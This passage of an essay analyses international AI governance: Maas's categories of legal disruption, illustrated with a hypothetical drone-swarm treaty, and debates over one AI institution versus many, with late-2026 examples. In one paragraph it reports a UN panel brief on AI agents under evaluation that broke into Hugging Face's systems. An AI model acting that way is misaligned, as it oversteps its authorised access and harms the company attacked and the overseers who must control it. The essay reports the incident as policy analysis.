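One member then deploys a swarm whose operator approves a mission once, and software selects fifty targets over the next hour. The member's lawyers say the operator approved all fifty attacks, but other members say she approved none, so the meaning of "approval", the treaty's central term, is now uncertain. If the members adopt a protocol that defines approval as a decision about a particular target, they have developed the treaty.

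The members could also automate enforcement of the ban. Software might compare each drone's flight log with the operator's recorded decisions and report any mismatch. The members could go further and require a lock that prevents the drone from firing without a coded approval for each target. The ban would then need little ordinary enforcement, but the lock could not detect whether the operator had thought about the target. An operator who approved every suggestion would still unlock the drone each time, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

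Now suppose a large producer of swarms blocks the protocol. Other members buy swarms and adopt the producer's reading of "approval". Within a few years the treaty has eroded, because its ban covers only weapons that nobody wants. The treaty might instead decline because a member uses AI to forge flight logs and accuse a rival of cheating, until governments stop trusting the reports and begin to withdraw. It might also decline because swarms become so effective that the strongest military power no longer sees any advantage in mutual restraint.

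The forged logs are an attack on the treaty, but they are also a reason to develop the law, because they make the treaty harder to enforce and so create a need for better rules of evidence. This form of forgery is possible only because the members automated monitoring, which is a case of displacement. The dispute over the swarm begins as a case for development and becomes a case of erosion only when the protocol fails.

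Liu and colleagues present their categories as ideal types and expect a technology to fit more than one. They note that drones create a need for clearer rules on liability, give police a new means of surveillance and help gangs smuggle drugs. Some overlap is unavoidable because the three categories describe different kinds of thing. Development is both a need for new law and lawmakers' response to it, displacement is a change of method, and destruction is a result. The typology is therefore useful as a checklist for someone drafting a treaty, but it is a poor basis for counting cases. Maas's forecast that AI will prove destructive can be tested only by following particular regimes for years.

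### What the 2020 model adds

Liu and colleagues adopt Maas's three categories and add an account of what precedes them. Their account begins with a "disruptive moment", when people in the legal system recognise that new behaviour has exposed a problem in the law. This moment need not come when the technology is invented. In the swarm example, the dispute began when a commander relied on a single approval, but engineers may have built the software long before.

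The model also distinguishes between disruption from outside the legal system and disruption that officials cause themselves. Legislators have to respond to self-driving cars, even though the cars' makers did not set out to change traffic law. When police adopt facial recognition to enforce existing law, the disruption comes from within the legal system. Displacement can then lead to development. In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, a court's reliance on an opaque program for predicting reoffending led to a debate about whether judges should use such systems in sentencing at all.

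Maas's article is narrower, since it covers only international law, but it gives more weight to whether powerful states still have reason to comply, which treaties depend on. Maas also forecasts which effects will prevail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not identify the conditions that favour one response over another, and that it needs more detail before anyone can use it to recognise a disruptive moment as it happens. Their model would help explain when and how the dispute over the drone treaty arose, while Maas's article would lead a negotiator to consider what the producer of swarms stands to lose.

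### Who would accept restraint

Rayón-Viña thinks the book does too little with this last point. She finds its diagnosis of governance disruption very clear, but objects that it treats the conflict over who gains and loses from each reform as a side issue. She thinks it should say more about why actors who benefit from opacity, or from the speed of technological change, would voluntarily restrain themselves.

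This is a fair criticism of the typology, since classifying what happens to law does not explain how states bargain over it. Maas does discuss the winners. His 2019 article names powerful states that gain strategic capabilities, and his 2021 paper includes "differential enabler" and "asymmetric weapon" among ten roles that AI could play in the international legal order. But identifying the winners does not give them a reason to hold back.

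Maas comes closer to an answer in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*. He writes that the conditions for governing technology have shifted abruptly in the past and could do so again, and refers readers to the book's seventh chapter. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report from the London think-tank Chatham House, is more pessimistic about this prospect. It argues that the political economy of AI makes binding coordination on many issues close to impossible, and that progress may have to wait until the consequences of inaction become too serious. It adds that companies, rather than states, increasingly control the leading models and the computing power behind them. A government that agreed to restraint would therefore still have to impose it on firms whose cooperation it needs.

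Waiting for conditions to shift gives those who benefit today no reason to act sooner, but Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest some inducements that might. Leading states could share the benefits of AI with allies and rivals, which might discourage a destabilising race to catch up. States with smaller AI industries could admit to their markets only foreign AI agents that met certain standards. But a leading state could stop sharing once its lead was secure, and Maas and Olasunkanmi list enforcing such promises among the obstacles to an agreement. Market access also matters less to an army that builds its own weapons than to a company that sells AI services.

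Their main proposal is to improve states' ability to make credible promises, because they consider it difficult to make states more willing to trust one another. This could help governments that want an agreement but fear that others will cheat. It largely does not address the problem of motive. The producer in the drone example refuses because it wants to keep its swarms, so it would still refuse if it had a more reliable way of promising to give them up.

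## One AI institution or many: regime complexity and the five-step framework

States that want rules for AI must also decide where to make them. They could create one organisation for all of AI, or divide the work among bodies that already deal with trade, weapons, aviation or human rights. Maas's third lens, regime complexity, comes from research on how such bodies help and hinder one another.

### From regimes to regime complexes

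Since the early 1980s, political scientists have used "regime" for the principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge in some field. They mostly studied regimes one at a time until 2004, when Kal Raustiala and David Victor examined the rules on plant genetic resources, such as seeds. Separate agreements on farming, biodiversity and trade determined who could own a plant variety. None outranked the others, and a government that lost an argument under one could raise it again under another. Raustiala and Victor called this arrangement a regime complex.

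*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines a regime complex as three or more regimes on a common issue whose members overlap and whose interactions may cause problems. In a centralised arrangement, one umbrella body has authority over the issue. Trade is close to centralised because of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

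Overlap between regimes can do damage. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These gases do not deplete the ozone layer but they warm the climate, so the treaty promoted gases that climate negotiators were trying to reduce. States corrected this nearly three decades later, in the Kigali Amendment.

*After Fragmentation* describes scholars as generally pessimistic about the growing density of institutions, since more rules can mean more conflicts between them. The international lawyer Peters (2017) thinks it is time to "bury the f-word", fragmentation, because courts have developed ways to reconcile different bodies of law. A regime complex can therefore be fairly orderly without a central authority. Her argument applies only partly to AI, where many instruments are voluntary and few disputes between states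 are likely to reach a court.

### The dispute over a central body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked for lessons about AI in the history of other regimes. In *Fragmentation and the Future*, also from 2020, they applied the same trade-offs to "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform human workers at every task.

The main arguments for a central body are that it could have more power and would cost less. WTO rules are so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. The UN Environment Programme has no such authority over environmental treaties, and turf wars and contradictory policies have followed. Separate forums cost more because each needs its own secretariat and machine-learning experts, who are scarce. Poorer states and civil-society groups also struggle to attend them all.

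But central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially hard because a few states have far larger stakes than the rest and because companies know more than governments.

A central body may also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one target, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. The WTO's appeals court, for example, stopped functioning in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

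Institutions also face a trade-off between breadth of membership and depth of obligations. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left.

With many institutions, small groups of like-minded states can move faster, and a powerful state can accept some rules without accepting all of them. Wyckoff (2025) argues in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only networked governance can respond to AI's pace, so governments should expand it rather than consolidate it. The drawbacks of having many institutions are conflicting rules and "forum shopping", in which states take an issue wherever they expect the best result. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted a UN trade body sympathetic to developing countries, pushed the subject to the World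 Intellectual Property Organization, and then moved it to the WTO over developing countries' protests.

Forum shopping can also break a deadlock, as when campaigners against landmines left the stalled UN talks and won a ban elsewhere. Having many forums does not guarantee protection from lobbyists, because a rich company can send people to all of them.

Historical examples do not settle the dispute. Cihon and colleagues concede that the WTO's power may owe more to American support than to its design. They conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. For now, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps. They suggest using surveys and software for this, but do not say how much conflict would justify centralising.

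### What Maas concludes, and proposals for an AI agency

*‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)* uses regime complexity to examine which instruments remain workable as global governance itself changes. Its summary contrasts comprehensive formal treaties with "fragmented ecologies of informal institutions" without choosing between them. Maas's clearest verdict from his doctoral years, reached with Cihon and Kemp, is conditional.

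The 2025 book appears to lean further towards many institutions. Rayón-Viña reports that Maas considers a dense, fragmented landscape of institutions the most realistic prospect and also defends it as more adaptable. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas makes the narrower point that governance can be effective without a centralised, worldwide treaty.

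Maas did not move steadily in that direction. In a talk, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024), he sketched a binding treaty under a main international organisation. States would negotiate it at a special UN conference over two to five years, and members would decide by majority vote. He also allowed for two or more closely coordinated institutions. He sorted proposals by function, using seven models he developed with José Jaime Villalobos.

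| Function | Precedent | A proposal for AI | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Global AI Observatory | Informs policy but does not prescribe it |
| Build political consensus | UN climate conferences | World AI Organisation | Standards are informal at first |
| Coordinate policies | International Civil Aviation Organization | International AI Organization | States may see little reason to join |
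| Enforce restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Needs very intrusive oversight |
| Respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | Acts after harm has begun |
| Conduct joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project | Models may leak, or research may speed up AI |
| Share benefits | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | Conditions of access are hard to agree |

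In the table, "an agency for AI" looks like several different proposals. A body that shares benefits aims for as many members as possible, whereas one that enforces restrictions needs members willing to admit inspectors. A single organisation that did both would still face the trade-off between breadth and depth.

### The five steps, applied in late 2026

Chapter 7 of both the thesis and the book presents a framework for analysing a regime in five steps: its origins, its topology, its evolution, the effects of its organisation, and strategies to keep it effective, resilient and coherent. The application below is not Maas's.

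An analyst first asks why states created an institution and what made it politically possible. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, which the United States vetoed at the G7 in 2019. The idea moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

The UN succeeded in creating a Scientific Panel on AI, with a weaker mandate. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who may not prescribe policy. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications and lets each party choose how to address risks from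 private companies.

Topology concerns which institutions cover which issues and how they connect. The UN panel's reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments that first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make binding decisions. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's preliminary report, released days before the Geneva meeting, as a shared evidence base for member states.

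Comparing mandates also shows that military AI, where Maas feared accidents most, has the least coverage. The panel covers only non-military AI, the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons are deadlocked.

The evidence that AI governance is consolidating is mixed. The OECD absorbed the Global Partnership on AI in 2024, but the AI summits have shifted focus, from "safety" in Britain in 2023 to "action" in France in 2025 and "impact" in India in 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

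Rival groups have also appeared. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded with 29 countries in July 2026. That month, according to The Global Blog's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded standards body anchored in the United States.

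The fourth step is to assess how this arrangement affects effectiveness and legitimacy. In July 2026, a small foreign ministry that wanted a say in both the UN and the Chinese projects needed delegates in Geneva on the 6th and in Shanghai on the 17th. Ideas also change as they pass between bodies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel adapted the OECD's and EU's definitions of AI in a way that obscures the role of human developers. If governments copy the panel's wording, they may find it harder to say who is responsible for a system.

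The first thematic brief from the UN Scientific Panel on AI shows how little authority the panel has. The brief concerns AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that stopping the agents gave no assurance that people can reliably control such systems, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But its mandate only allows it to advise. More power might not help, because it would give governments more reason to interfere. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator, warns that scientific bodies wither when they lose the balance between credibility and political legitimacy.

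The final step is choosing strategies. In his 2024 talk, Maas recommends coordinating with neighbouring regimes and writing rules that members can amend without unanimity. One modest measure would be a common format for reporting AI incidents. In its brief, the panel suggests adapting incident reporting from aviation and medicine. Governments could adopt the format in the forums they already belong to, without first agreeing on a new organisation.

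Institutions can also enlist companies. The Council of Europe (2026) has signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI. The agreement brings in expertise, but it also gives Microsoft more access to the institution behind the law that is supposed to restrain the company.

### How AI could mend or widen the gaps

AI may itself change how well these bodies fit together. Seven of the ten roles in Maas's 2021 paper are most relevant to the choice between one institution and many, though the examples here are not his.

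AI is a "canary in the coal mine" when it reveals that regimes need to harmonise their rules. For example, if an AI agent broke into computers in several countries, the incident would quickly show where reporting duties differ. AI can also be a "generator" of fault lines between regimes. An advanced chip is both a traded good and a military input, so a trade lawyer and an export-control official may reach opposite conclusions about the same shipment.

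Automation could then be a "patch" or a "cure" for fragmentation, or an "accelerator" of it. Software that compares draft rules and flags contradictions would be a patch, and is similar to the monitoring tools Cihon and colleagues proposed. A cure would have to remove the contradictions, which is much harder because governments sometimes want them. The rich countries that moved intellectual property to the WTO, for example, would not have wanted software to point out the conflict. Automation would accelerate fragmentation if rival blocs each trained their own system to interpret treaties, using the rulings they preferred.

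The effect also depends on who has the tools. A ministry with three lawyers could use a language model to follow documents from a dozen forums, which would weaken one argument for centralisation. But AI would be a "differential enabler" that helps large states more if they could also use it to predict which forums would favour them. A state or group might also use AI as an "asymmetric weapon" to contest rules it could not defeat in open negotiation.

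### Whether the framework predicts anything

Cihon and colleagues predicted in 2020 that fragmentation would probably persist, and it has. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick also expected several institutions instead of one. Geith finds a collection of young, partly overlapping arrangements in *The AI governance regime complex* (2026). Both forecasts were right but fairly safe, since governments rarely give one body authority over a whole subject.

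Forecasts about how AI governance will be organised are riskier. *Mapping global AI governance*, a 2021 study, reported early signs of consolidation around the OECD. The OECD's definition of AI influenced later ones, but China, which is not an OECD member, has since founded its own organisation. An analyst using the five steps would have known to watch for such a change, but not which direction it would take.

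*Digital Disintegration* offers a competing explanation, in which states form exclusive "techno-blocs" to control chips, computing power and other inputs, partly to confront the power of private AI firms. On this view, governments will increasingly have to pick a side. Research on forum shopping, however, suggests that smaller states have a reason to join both sides and play them off against each other.

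These expectations can be compared with events. Caixin Global reports that Washington has warned signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement that they cannot belong to both camps. If most governments comply, memberships outside the UN will overlap much less, and overlapping membership is part of Cihon and colleagues' definition of a regime complex. If many join both groups and keep their places in both, the techno-bloc account will look too simple. The five steps point an analyst to this evidence, but the analyst has to add other theories to make predictions.
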